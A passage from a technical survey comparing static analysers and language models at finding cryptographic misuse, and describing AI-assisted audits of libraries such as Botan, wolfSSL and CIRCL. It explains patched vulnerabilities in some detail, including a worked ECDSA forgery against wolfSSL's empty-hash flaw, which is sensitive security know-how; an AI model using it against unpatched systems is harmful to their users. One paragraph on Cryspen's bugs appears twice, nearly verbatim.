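cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)
```

CryptoGuard, a Java analyser, handles the equivalent code by backward slicing. It starts from the relevant argument of the encryption call, here the key, and works backwards through the program, keeping only the statements that affect this argument. If it reaches a constant, it reports a misuse. Some constants in a slice are harmless, such as the number 32 when it sets the length of a random key. CryptoGuard therefore applies further rules, based on knowledge of cryptography, to discard constants that don't affect security.

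CogniCrypt, also for Java, checks code against rules that describe correct use and reports any departure from them. The rules, written in a language called CrySL, can state which algorithms are acceptable, in what order a program must call the functions and where a key must come from. This approach can catch mistakes that nobody has listed, but it can also flag safe code that a rule's author did not foresee.

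GitHub's CodeQL first converts a program into a database of facts, such as which function calls which and where each value goes. It then runs queries that search the database for paths from a source, such as a constant, to a sink, such as the key argument of an encryption function. This is called data-flow analysis, and programmers can write their own queries.

All three depend on their rules. Masood and Vargas Martin point out that CryptoGuard recognises "DES" as a weak cipher but misses "des", although Java accepts both spellings.

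### Precision and recall

Suppose a project makes 1,000 calls to cryptographic functions, and 20 of them are insecure. An analyser reports 50 calls as insecure, and 15 of those are.

- Precision is the share of reports that are correct: 15/50 = 30%.
- Recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports: 15/20 = 75%.

Many studies combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is 43% here. A tool that flagged all 1,000 calls would have 100% recall but 2% precision, for an F1 of about 4%. Flagging everything scores far better on a benchmark where most programs are flawed.

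### Four analysers on 328 Go projects

Weak randomness accounts for about a third of the reports in the study by Andersson and Monperrus. The study's 328 projects all rely on cryptography, and the median project has about 59,000 lines of code.

| Analyser | Misuse classes covered, of 14 | Projects it failed to analyse | Reports | Median time per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 5 | 27 | 256 | 219 seconds |
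| Gopher | 13 | 75 | 1,266 | 63 seconds |
| Gosec | 6 | 0 | 4,196 | 29 seconds |
| Snyk Code | 4 | 0 | 1,755 | 16 seconds |

The 7,473 reports correspond to 6,152 distinct detections, and all four tools agreed on only 1.3% of these, or about 80. Of Gosec's detections, 92.6% were unique to Gosec, whereas 81.7% of CodeQL's were shared with at least one other tool.

Some of this disagreement is inevitable, because the four tools have only three of the 14 classes in common: weak random numbers, short keys and TLS settings. But they also disagreed within those classes. All four flagged the same line in 80 of the 1,391 TLS detections, and these 80 were nearly all the cases of full agreement in the study.

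The paper describes the 7,473 reports as misuses, but without a ground truth it can't give precision or recall for any tool. It also tests no language model. Andersson and Monperrus checked some small samples by hand. Three of five TLS reports made only by Gosec were false alarms. Five made only by Snyk Code included no false alarms, and five made by all the tools were correct.

They suggest running several tools together, since findings that overlap are more often right. That may help, but tools can agree on a flaw that doesn't matter. CodeQL, Gosec and Snyk Code agreed on five short keys, four of which were in mock or example code. Chen, Liu and colleagues make a related complaint in *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses* that a decade of papers report thousands of rule violations but seldom assess whether the alarms are correct and meaningful.

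### Early comparisons with language models

Masood and Vargas Martin compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with three analysers on labelled Java programs. They used 181 programs from CryptoAPI-Bench, 144 of them flawed, and 975 from the OWASP Benchmark, 477 of them flawed. The last row of the table shows what a tool would score if it flagged every program.

| Tool | CryptoAPI-Bench: precision | Recall | OWASP: precision | Recall |
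|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.2% | 97.9% | 48.9% | 100% |
| CryptoGuard | 86.3% | 83.3% | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 80.1% | 78.5% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| Snyk Code | 75.6% | 64.6% | 48.9% | 100% |
| Flag everything | 79.6% | 100% | 48.9% | 100% |

On CryptoAPI-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was 87.6% and CryptoGuard's was 84.8%. Masood and Vargas Martin conclude from this that the model surpassed the analysers, but flagging every program as misuse would have scored 88.6%. The model did not identify any safe program as safe in either set. According to the paper, this is because it tended to suggest best practices even for sound code, and then labelled the code as misuse.

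GPT-4o-mini did show some understanding on a set of 30 programs, all but one of which disguise a misuse to get past analysers. One program replaces the A in the cipher name "AES" with a D, which gives DES. The model flagged this program and explained the trick correctly, but it also flagged the only safe program.

Masood and Vargas Martin's *Beyond Rules* (2025) added tests of Llama 3.0 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 30 programs each from CryptoAPI-Bench and OWASP. Neither model classified any of the safe programs as safe. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly classified two of the seven safe programs from CryptoAPI-Bench and four of the 18 from OWASP, but it missed three of the 23 flawed programs from CryptoAPI-Bench. *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (Firouzi, Ghafari and Ebrahimi, 2024) also reports that ChatGPT can beat leading analysers with the right prompts. Its evidence comes mainly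 from CryptoAPI-Bench, where a high score is easy to get.

### The same model with rules and context

GPT-4o-mini did much better in the 2025 experiments of Cho and colleagues. Their detector, CRYPTBARA, first finds calls to 204 common cryptographic functions and classes in a Python project. It then traces where the arguments come from and which functions lead to each call. The model receives the code, these dependencies and 11 rules, with an instruction not to assume that the code contains a misuse. It answers five times, and CRYPTBARA uses the majority answer.

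The team tested several versions of the prompt on 96 flawed and 540 safe files from PyCryptoBench, along with Cryptolation, a conventional analyser.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model with code only | 98.6% | 72.9% |
| Model with code and dependencies | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| Model with code and rules | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Model with code, rules and dependencies | 93.1% | 97.9% |
| Cryptolation | 100% | 58.3% |

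Given only the code, the model wrongly flagged just one of the 540 safe files. So GPT-4o-mini's tendency to flag everything is not fixed. The two studies differ in language, programs and prompts, and it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Most of the gain in recall came from the rules, and the dependencies helped only when the model also had the rules.

On 47 files from real projects, 26 of them flawed, CRYPTBARA had 87.5% precision and 80.8% recall, for an F1 of 84%. Cryptolation's F1 was 70.6%, slightly below the 71.2% that flagging every file would give. The sample is small. Cryptolation found more of the flaws in keys and randomness, 13 of 15 against CRYPTBARA's 11. The team also ran CRYPTBARA on popular projects, where it reported 172 misuses. They told maintainers about 22 of these, and when they published, four had a patch and 11 were still under discussion.

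*CryptoScope* (2025) supplies models with relevant cryptographic facts from a database. This raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage score from 36 to 55 but lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 53 to 49.

All of these comparisons use models that were out of date by December 2026. Claude Mythos Preview has since found coding errors in major cryptographic libraries, which is usually harder than spotting a fixed key. The best current models would therefore probably find nearly all the misuse in these benchmarks, but how often they would flag safe code is less certain.

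### Where rules win and where models win

A static analyser gives the same reports every time it checks the same code, and it is fast enough to run after every change to a program with millions of lines. In Masood and Vargas Martin's tests, Snyk Code checked the 975 OWASP programs in 52 seconds, while GPT-4o-mini took 71 minutes.

A model's answers can vary between runs, so Cho and colleagues take the majority answer from five runs. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority would be right 94% of the time. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

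Models do better than static analysers when the code's purpose matters. In an example from Cho and colleagues, a program asks the user for a key and uses the words "default key" if the user leaves it blank. An analyser may follow the data and still miss that this fallback is dangerous. A model can also recognise that a company's own function is a wrapper around AES, even if no rule mentions the function's name. As with weak randomness, comments can help a model or mislead it. Manolov and colleagues instructed the model that graded code in their CIPHER benchmark to ignore comments and reassuring names such as "secure_key".

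Some misuse appears only when separate functions are combined. In *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied servers that offer tools to language models through the Model Context Protocol. One function might shorten a password to make a key, and another might encrypt with whatever key it receives. If a user asks the model to encrypt a file with a password, it may pass the key from the first function to the second, although no line of the server's code connects them. Their analyser, which accounts for such combinations, reported misuse in 19.7% of the 720 servers that contained cryptographic code.

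### Is MD5 safe for a cache key?

MD5 is a good test of whether a reviewer understands what a hash is being used for. Yan and colleagues note that it is acceptable for detecting accidental file corruption but dangerous for storing passwords. Using MD5 to name cache files also looks harmless, since the program only needs a short name for each stored item. A rule that flags every use of MD5 would seem to raise a false alarm in that case.

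The Go web framework Beego used MD5 in this way, so two cache keys with the same MD5 digest shared a file. Andersson and Monperrus explain that an attacker could use this to overwrite a legitimate entry and make the site serve a malicious response. Beego's maintainers treated this use of MD5 as a vulnerability, CVE-2024-55885. They switched to SHA-256 in version 2.3.4, according to OSV's *Beego Vulnerable to Collision Hazards of MD5 in Cache Key Filenames* (2024).

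Whether this can happen depends on who chooses the cache keys. The practical attacks on MD5 create two new inputs with the same digest, but they can't find a match for an input someone else has already chosen. An application is therefore safe from them if its developers wrote all the keys, such as "front-page". If the keys include text from visitors, an attacker may be able to create two keys that collide, have the site store a page under one, and replace that page through the other. OpenCVE's entry of the same name (2024) lists no known exploitation.

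Beego's maintainers can't know what keys other people's applications will use, so they were right to replace MD5. The rule that flags every MD5 call would have caught Beego's use of it, but among many other reports. In the Go study, Snyk Code reported insecure algorithms 1,259 times, mostly MD5 and SHA-1. A model that dismisses every MD5 cache key as harmless would have missed the problem in Beego. A reviewer has to trace where the keys come from to judge such a case.

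### Combining models and analysers

In the most common combination, the analyser reports possible misuses and the model filters out false alarms. In the earlier example, the analyser produced 15 correct reports and 35 false alarms. If a model discards 30 of the false alarms and one correct report, precision rises from 30% to 74% and recall falls from 75% to 70%. A filter can never raise recall, because it can't add misuses that the analyser missed.

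*ZeroFalse* (2025) used ten models to filter CodeQL's alerts about Java programs, and reports fewer false positives with high recall. *FP-Predictor* (2026) trains a model specifically to recognise false warnings about Java cryptography. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports from earlier work that general coding agents can remove most of an analyser's false positives but may also discard real vulnerabilities. It adds that most evaluations measure only the final result, so they don't show how a model responds when the analyser is wrong.

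In CRYPTBARA, the analyser instead collects the context for the model's decision. In *CryptoLLM*, Baek, Lee and Kim (2024) likewise cut programs down to the relevant slices, then classify them with a small, specially trained model. They report an F1 of 93.5% on CryptoAPI-Bench.

The reverse design leaves the decision to the analyser. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a model reconstructs the code around a warning as a small test program. The system drops the warning only if an analyser called Eva rules out the error in that program. The study used 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. With GPT-5.5, the system removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and no real bugs, which raised precision from 20% to 41%. When the models made the decision themselves, each discarded some real bugs.

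None of those warnings concerned cryptography. The method suits errors that an analyser can formally rule out, but an analyser cannot formally determine whether a digest has to resist attackers. Another reverse design, IRIS, may be easier to apply to cryptography. According to *Trusting the Tool*, a model identifies which functions are sources and sinks of sensitive data, and an analyser then searches the whole project. The model could identify a company's own encryption wrappers so that the analyser can follow keys into them.

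### Misuse in code that models write

Models also write code that misuses cryptographic libraries. For CIPHER, Manolov and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt for each of 150 tasks. One encouraged bad practice, one gave no security advice and one spelled out good practice. At least one flaw appeared in 76.9% of samples from the first version, 74.2% from the second and 71.7% from the third, so asking for secure code helped very little. The models often avoided the mistake that the prompt named but made others. When the prompt gave good advice instead of bad, the share of flawed samples fell from 77.1% to 64.0% for GPT-5.1 but rose from 65.3% to 73.7% for its coding version, GPT-5.1 Codex.

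These rates depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. The grader, GPT-4o, counts missing authentication unless the prompt assigns that task elsewhere, and it also counts minor faults such as tying a program to one signature algorithm. When people checked 210 of its verdicts, its precision was about 87% and its recall about 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest flaw rate of the seven models, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 Coder 7B had the lowest. The stronger model may have written longer programs with more to criticise.

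The headline figure of 57% that Elsayed and colleagues give for Rust code comes from error handling. In 32 of the 56 programs that compiled, a failed cryptographic operation, such as decrypting a damaged message, would crash the program. Only two programs had a critical flaw. One had the reused nonce described earlier, and the other had a fixed key. The prompts had already specified a sound authenticated cipher, which ruled out many possible mistakes. The programs that did not compile often called functions that don't exist.

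In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misuse by changing a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They built 48,000 pairs of programs that differ only in whether one choice is secure or insecure, and recorded the difference in activations within each pair. These differences were similar across programming languages for the same kind of misuse, but had little in common across different kinds. The team still extracted one shared direction per model. Adding it to the activations as the model wrote raised the share of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points in five small open models.

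The training pairs treat CBC as the secure alternative to ECB and do not require authentication. A model that learns this preference could still write a program with a padding oracle.

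## Auditing cryptographic libraries and confirming the findings

Faults inside a cryptographic library are less common than mistakes in the programs that call it, but one fault can affect all of those programs. In 2026 agents found dozens of library faults, which were implementation flaws rather than weaknesses in the algorithms. An agent can write a convincing report in minutes whether or not the flaw is real, so most of the effort in an audit goes into confirming its reports.

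### The steps of an audit

1. Choose the code. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, had the model rank every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses data from the internet gets a 5. Each copy of the model then took a different file, starting with the 5s, so that the copies would not all find the same bug.
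2. Supply the specification. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports. By reviewing the code alone, the model found 11. When the researchers also stated the rule that the code was supposed to follow, it found 20. The bugs came from database, image and compression software, and one relevant rule probably helps more than a whole standard would. For a cryptographic library, the rules are in documents such as NIST's signature standard.
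3. Generate candidates. Carlini and colleagues ran the model in a container without internet access and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. It could run the software to test its ideas. Another copy of the model then judged whether each report was real and important.
4. Reproduce each candidate with a test. For memory errors, a tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when it touches memory that it shouldn't. A missing check crashes nothing, so the tester has to build an input that the library should reject and show that it accepts it.
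5. Judge the severity. This depends on whether ordinary builds include the faulty code, who can send it data, and what an attacker gains.
6. Report privately. The maintainers need the test, the affected versions and preferably a patch. Anthropic gives them up to 135 days before it publishes the details.
7. Check the fix. Run the test again on the corrected version, make sure that valid inputs still work, and look for the same mistake in related code.

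### A forged certificate in Botan

Claude found a flaw in Botan, a C++ cryptography library. A TLS client keeps a list of root certificates that it trusts, and Botan's function certificate_known was supposed to check whether a given certificate was on that list. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, the function compared only the owner's name and a key identifier, both of which anyone who makes a certificate can choose. An attacker could copy them from a real root into a forged certificate for any website. Botan would then treat the forged certificate as the trusted root and check its signature against the attacker's own key.

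OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* explains that the function had a misleading name and that version 3.11.0 added code relying on that name. A reviewer who read only the new code could easily have missed the problem.

In the test, Botan accepted the forged certificate, OpenSSL rejected it, and Botan rejected a control certificate with an unrelated name. The control showed that the test program did not simply accept every certificate. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported the bug on 27 March 2026, disclosed that a language model had found it, and personally vouched for the report's correctness. The proposed one-line fix compares the certificate from the list with the one the server presented. Botan released a patch ten days after the report.

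The same release, 3.11.1, fixed another authentication flaw, which let a client skip its certificate. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31028 · Randombit · Botan* (2026) lists it under Ben Smyth's name, so it does not belong among Claude's findings.

### wolfSSL and the empty hash

Claude's most serious published finding in a cryptographic library was in wolfSSL, which manufacturers use in cars, aircraft and electricity grids. A certificate names its signature algorithm, but the verifier chooses which algorithm to run based on the type of the certificate authority's key. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains that wolfSSL never checked that the two matched. If a certificate named Ed25519, which does its own hashing, wolfSSL skipped the hash. If the authority had an ECDSA key, wolfSSL then ran ECDSA on an empty hash, which counts as h = 0.

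An ECDSA verifier computes s⁻¹ · (hG + rQ) and compares the result's x-coordinate with r. If h = 0, the expression reduces to s⁻¹ · r · Q. A forger can pick any number k, compute kQ from the public key Q, take r from its x-coordinate and set s = r · k⁻¹. Then s⁻¹ · r = k, so the verifier computes kQ and accepts the signature.

In the earlier example with n = 67, suppose k = 44 and the coordinate of kQ gives r = 9. The inverse of 44 is 32, so s = 9 · 32 = 288, which is 20 mod 67. The verifier multiplies 9 by the inverse of 20, which is 57, and gets 513, or 44 mod 67, which equals k. The forger does not need the private key, and the same signature works for any certificate because the verification equation no longer depends on the certificate's contents. wolfSSL fixed the flaw on 8 April, 13 days after the report.

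wolfSSL has published its own account. Its library has about two million lines of code, and it already used static analysis, random testing, outside reviewers and two AI tools of its own. It was also spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, none of which found what Mythos Preview did. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own description, although the account gives no number for reports that turned out to be wrong.

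wolfSSL puts Mythos Preview's contribution at eight vulnerabilities. The list that Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, reposted supports this. It has 21 entries and credits one to Carlini and seven to the security firm Calif, working with Claude and Anthropic. A further flaw appears in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl*. One decryption interface returned messages without verifying their authentication tags. Adding it gives the total of 22 that wolfSSL announced for the release.

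### Seven bugs in Cloudflare's CIRCL

CIRCL is Cloudflare's experimental Go library of advanced and post-quantum cryptography. In July 2026 the security firm zkSecurity described seven bugs that its AI tools had found in it, and Cloudflare has fixed them all. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes three set-ups: a model with a simple prompt, a model with "skills" (instructions that the firm's experts maintain), and zkao, the firm's audit agent.

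| Bug in CIRCL | Found by | AI's severity | Cloudflare's severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold RSA computes powers in floating point | Opus 4.6 with skills | Critical | Low |
| The maker of a proof can choose its security level | Opus 4.6 with skills | High | Low |
| Combined BLS signatures lack a check that the messages differ | Opus 4.6 with skills | Medium | High |
| An encoding drops minus signs, so two different values look the same | Opus 4.6 with skills | High | Low |
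| A faulty condition bypasses the checks on pre-shared keys | GPT-5.3 with skills | Medium | Medium (duplicate report) |
| Threshold RSA computes coefficients in 64-bit integers | Opus 4.6 with skills | High | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption splits secrets wrongly for "and" conditions | zkao | Critical | Critical |

Attribute-based encryption lets a sender specify who can read a message, for example anyone who is both a doctor and a member of the cardiology department. The bug in the last row broke this access control completely.

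The tools produced many more candidates than these seven. People at zkSecurity confirmed each bug, checked whether an attacker could exploit it, simplified the demonstrations where necessary and dealt with Cloudflare. Chaliasos and Pham don't give the number of candidates, so readers can't calculate the tools' precision.

They also name only one finder per bug, so the simple prompt may have found some of the bugs even though none is listed under it. zkSecurity says that the current version of zkao finds all seven, but it sells zkao and so has an interest in this comparison. Cloudflare's fixes are independent evidence that the bugs were real. In a later post, zkSecurity acknowledged that its AI auditors had missed some bugs that the firm found afterwards.

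### Powers that do not fit

Threshold RSA splits a private key among several players, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. A dealer makes the secret the constant term of a polynomial and gives each player the polynomial's value at that player's number. With f(x) = 7 + 3x, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 13, and together they recover the secret as 2 · 10 − 13 = 7. If player 2 receives 12 by mistake, the two players recover 8 instead, and player 2 can't detect the error from the number 12 alone.

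If signing takes 27 players, the polynomial has terms up to x²⁶. CIRCL computed each power as a float64, a number format with 53 binary digits of precision, and then converted it to a 64-bit integer. Above 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, a float64 can't hold every whole number. For example, 3³⁴ is 16,677,181,699,666,569, but a float64 stores it as 16,677,181,699,666,568.

Player 100 needs 100²⁶ = 10⁵², which is 2⁵² · 5⁵². The power of two takes up no precision, but 5⁵² has 121 binary digits, more than a float64 can hold, so a float64 rounds the result. Converting it to a 64-bit integer also fails, because 64-bit integers can't exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. The player therefore gets a wrong key share, and the group may be unable to sign.

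Chaliasos and Pham correctly give 20¹⁶ as a smaller case that already breaks the code. The conversion to an integer fails because the number, about 6.6 × 10²⁰, is too large. Rounding is not the cause, since a float64 holds 20¹⁶ exactly because its odd factor, 5¹⁶, has only 38 binary digits.

With five players and a minimum of three, the largest power is 5² = 25 and the code works correctly, so tests on small groups would not have exposed the bug. An agent can confirm it by computing the same powers exactly in Python and comparing the results.

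### Why the severities disagree

The AI rated the float64 bug critical because it produces wrong keys. Cloudflare rated it low, citing its low likelihood. Across the seven bugs, the AI's ratings matched Cloudflare's on two, were too high on four and were too low on one.

zkSecurity saw a similar pattern in bron-crypto, a Go library for jointly held keys from the company Bron Labs. Of the four bugs that Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 3*, describe in detail, the AI rated three higher than Bron Labs did and agreed on the fourth. They suggest that a model can't see which programs call a library function, so it assumes the worst. One of the four bugs reversed the check that a point lies on its elliptic curve, so the function accepted bad points and rejected good ones. That can expose a private key, but Bron's own protocols never call the function.

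Carlini and colleagues report much better agreement for Mythos Preview. Professional reviewers gave exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. Mythos Preview is a stronger model than Opus 4.6, but the reviewers were also contractors working for Anthropic, not maintainers who knew how people use the software. Claude and an outside firm both gave a high severity rating to a repeated nonce in wolfSSL's support for the Korean cipher ARIA, while wolfSSL rated it medium, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*. Using ARIA in wolfSSL requires a proprietary library that few customers have.

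Models can also rate a flaw too low. Claude rated the Botan flaw high, while OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) lists it as 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Official scores also vary a little. Red Hat gave wolfSSL's empty-hash flaw a 10 and the US vulnerability database gave it 9.3, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*. A model's rating is useful for deciding which candidates to check first, but the final rating should come from someone who knows where the code runs.

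### OpenSSL's flaws and who found them

In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE says its AI system found all of them. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, AISLE's own post, lists one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. OpenSSL has historically had less than one flaw a year rated high or above. Three of the 12 dated from 1998 to 2000. Many of the 12 were memory errors, but one was a cryptographic flaw in an authenticated encryption mode called OCB, which could leave the last bytes of a message neither encrypted nor authenticated.

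OpenSSL's records show that AISLE's staff find real flaws in the library. A September 2025 advisory from OpenSSL (2025) credits Stanislav Fort of AISLE with reporting a flaw and writing its fix. In OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, AISLE's Guido Vranken shares credit for a June 2026 flaw with researchers from elsewhere. These credits list people and their employers but not the methods they used. Vranken, for instance, also wrote Cryptofuzz, a conventional tool that feeds the same random inputs to several libraries and compares the answers. The main evidence that AI made the January discoveries is therefore AISLE's own claim.

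OpenSSL and wolfSSL each released another large set of fixes at the end of September. OpenSSL fixed 14 flaws, according to 窓の杜's *「OpenSSL」に14件のセキュリティ欠陥、修正版が公開。「OpenSSL 3.0」はサポート終了* (2026). One, rated high severity, was in DTLS, a version of TLS for connections that can lose packets. It could leak the contents of memory or crash a program, but The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) found no reports of attacks.

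wolfSSL fixed 11 flaws, three of them rated high, as Ishikiriyama (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.4 Release Blog*, reports. The post thanks Anthropic's open-source programme along with several security firms and individuals, including Jack Lloyd, who maintains Botan. It does not match them to particular flaws, so the 11 can't be added to the count of AI findings.

### Sixteen reported bugs in Cryspen's libraries

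Cryspen sells cryptographic software that it promotes as formally verified, meaning that a computer has checked a mathematical proof about the code. In early 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software reported 16 bugs in six Cryspen projects. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), which describes the last five, does not mention AI. These bugs can't be counted as AI findings without evidence that a model found them, but they show what an audit should look for in code with a reputation for safety.

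One function rejected about three quarters of valid ECDSA signatures. A signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the usual encoding adds a zero byte to any number whose first bit is 1. The code accepted only 32 bytes per number, so a signature passed only if both numbers had a first bit of 0, which happens about one time in four. A test with ten random signatures would almost certainly have caught the bug, since all ten would pass only about once in a million tries.

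Symbolic Software also found a TLS client that accepted any server's certificate, a program that crashed on malformed messages, and encryption code that dropped the authentication tag. A correct receiver would reject messages without the tag, so this last bug would usually cause a failed connection, though Symbolic Software describes it as a loss of all integrity protection.

Symbolic Software also found a TLS client that accepted any server's certificate, a program that crashed on malformed messages, and encryption code that dropped the authentication tag. A correct receiver would reject messages without the tag, so the last bug would usually cause a failed connection, although Symbolic Software describes it as a loss of all integrity protection.

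The two companies also argued over disclosure. Symbolic Software said it proposed four fixes and that Cryspen closed the proposals, blocked it from the project, and then applied the fixes without credit. Cryspen called the disclosures irresponsible and said it had not had time to act before publication. They disagreed about severity too. Symbolic Software rated a repeated nonce critical, while Cryspen rated it medium.

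### What kinds of flaw the agents find

The next table sorts the bugs by type. "Wrong checks" includes missing checks, and a few bugs could fit in more than one column.

| Source | Memory errors | Wrong checks | Wrong arithmetic | Departures from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL 5.9.1, Claude's nine | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| wolfSSL 5.9.1, the other 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CIRCL | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
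| bron-crypto, the four described | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Botan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryspen, the last five minus the false positive (no AI mentioned) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In wolfSSL, Claude mostly found missing checks, while the other reporters mostly found memory errors. Some of those reporters may also have used AI, since wolfSSL said it had received many good AI-assisted reports for that release. CIRCL and bron-crypto are written in Go, which prevents most memory errors.

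Only two of the 21 bugs from Claude and zkSecurity are memory errors, which makes the findings harder to confirm. Carlini and colleagues had no false positives among the memory errors that AddressSanitizer confirmed, but they say they don't have this near-perfect check for logic bugs. To confirm a logic bug, someone has to work out what the code should have done.

Sometimes a finding is easy to confirm. In bron-crypto, a program had to combine two encrypted numbers, x′ and x″, into an encryption of 3x′ + x″. It combined them in the wrong order and produced an encryption of x′ + 3x″. With x′ = 5 and x″ = 6, the result should be 21 but is 23, so a single test with known numbers exposes the bug.

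### What a confirmed finding costs

The clearest cost figures come from other kinds of software. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and got several dozen findings for under $20,000. If there were 40, each cost less than $500 in model usage on average. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

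These figures exclude the cost of checking the candidates. Suppose a scan costs $2,000 and returns 100 candidates, ten of them real. If an expert who charges $200 an hour spends an hour on each, checking costs $20,000. Each confirmed finding then costs $2,200, including $200 for the model. Halving the number of false candidates would save $9,000, compared with $1,000 from halving the price of the model.

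Chaliasos and Pham found that a given model with a similar prompt keeps returning roughly the same bugs, so repeating the same set-up more than a few times adds little and is a poor use of money. zkSecurity had advertised at zkao's launch that the chance of finding bugs compounds with repeated runs. The two claims can both be true if the firm improves the agent between runs.

For the same reason, different people increasingly report the same bugs. Cloudflare had already received a report of one of the seven CIRCL bugs. Another researcher reported one of AISLE's OpenSSL flaws 33 days after AISLE did. zkSecurity had 30 findings in bron-crypto, but the maintainers fixed 26 before the firm had time to validate them. Chaliasos and Pham suspect that Bron Labs had run a model on its own code. An attacker with the same model could find the same bugs, so maintainers have good reason to run widely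 available models before each release.

### The load on maintainers

Maintainers spend time on every report, including the wrong ones. The project behind the download tool curl cancelled its bug bounty around the time of AISLE's January findings. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had complained for months about plausible AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

Accurate reports also create work. wolfSSL fixed 22 vulnerabilities in version 5.9.1, 32 in 5.9.2 and 11 in 5.9.4. The latest drop may mean the backlog is shrinking, though one release is not much evidence. wolfSSL is a company with paid staff and takes 36 hours on average to fix a reported flaw, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. OpenSSL published fixes in June, August and September, and every program that includes its own copy of the library has to update each time. The August advisory from Mraz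 (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]* concerned a flaw that could make a server free the same memory twice, which would usually just crash it.

To avoid overwhelming maintainers, Anthropic has professional reviewers check its most severe findings before sending them, which also slows the process. Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

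## Finding code whose running time depends on secrets

The flaws in Botan and wolfSSL made those libraries accept something they should have rejected, so a test could expose them. A timing leak is an implementation flaw that is harder to spot, because the code always gives the right answer and only its running time depends on a secret. Sometimes the leak exists only in the compiled program.

### Guessing a tag byte by byte

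The obvious way to compare a message's 16-byte tag with the recomputed one stops at the first difference:

```python
def same_tag(a, b):
    for i in range(16):
        if a[i] != b[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

To forge a message, an attacker tries all 256 values for the tag's first byte. The code takes slightly longer to reject the tag with the right value, because the loop goes on to the second byte. The attacker keeps that value and repeats the process for the next byte. The whole tag takes at most 16 · 256 = 4,096 tries, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ for blind guessing, although noise forces the attacker to repeat each try many times. An early timing attack recovered passwords on TENEX, a 1970s operating system (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025, *KyberSlash*).

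The constant-time version always reads all 16 bytes:

```python
def same_tag(a, b):
    diff = 0
    for i in range(16):
        diff |= a[i] ^ b[i]
    return diff == 0
```

The OR operation (|) keeps every 1 that the XORs (^) produce, so diff ends at 0 only if the tags match. Real programs should instead call a tested function such as Python's hmac.compare_digest. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Analysis* lists equivalents for other languages.

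### The constant-time rules

Constant-time code is code whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secret values. Programmers follow three rules to achieve this:

- **No branches on secrets.** Repeated squaring computes 44²³ with four squarings and three other multiplications, but 44¹⁶ needs only the four squarings. The running time therefore reveals how many ones the exponent has in binary.
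- **No memory addresses that depend on secrets.** Processors keep recently used memory in a fast cache, typically in lines of 64 bytes. A 256-byte AES substitution table fills four lines, so an attacker who learns which line a lookup used learns two bits of the secret index.
- **No secrets in instructions whose duration varies.** Division is the usual example. On some older ARM chips, multiplication also took between two and five cycles, depending on the numbers.

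According to *SoK* (Brumley, 2026), attackers have eventually exploited every relaxation of these rules. Intel, for example, considered it safe for a secret to select an address within a single cache line. It contributed code based on this principle to OpenSSL as a defence against timing attacks, but the CacheBleed attack later recovered an RSA key from that code.

To look up a table entry safely when its index is secret, a program reads the whole table and uses a mask to discard all but the right entry. This is easy to get wrong. The printed example of a safe lookup in *Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) loops over the table but reads `array[sec]` each time instead of `array[i]`. The code returns the right value, so an ordinary test would pass, but the address it reads still depends on the secret.

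### KyberSlash and the unexpected division

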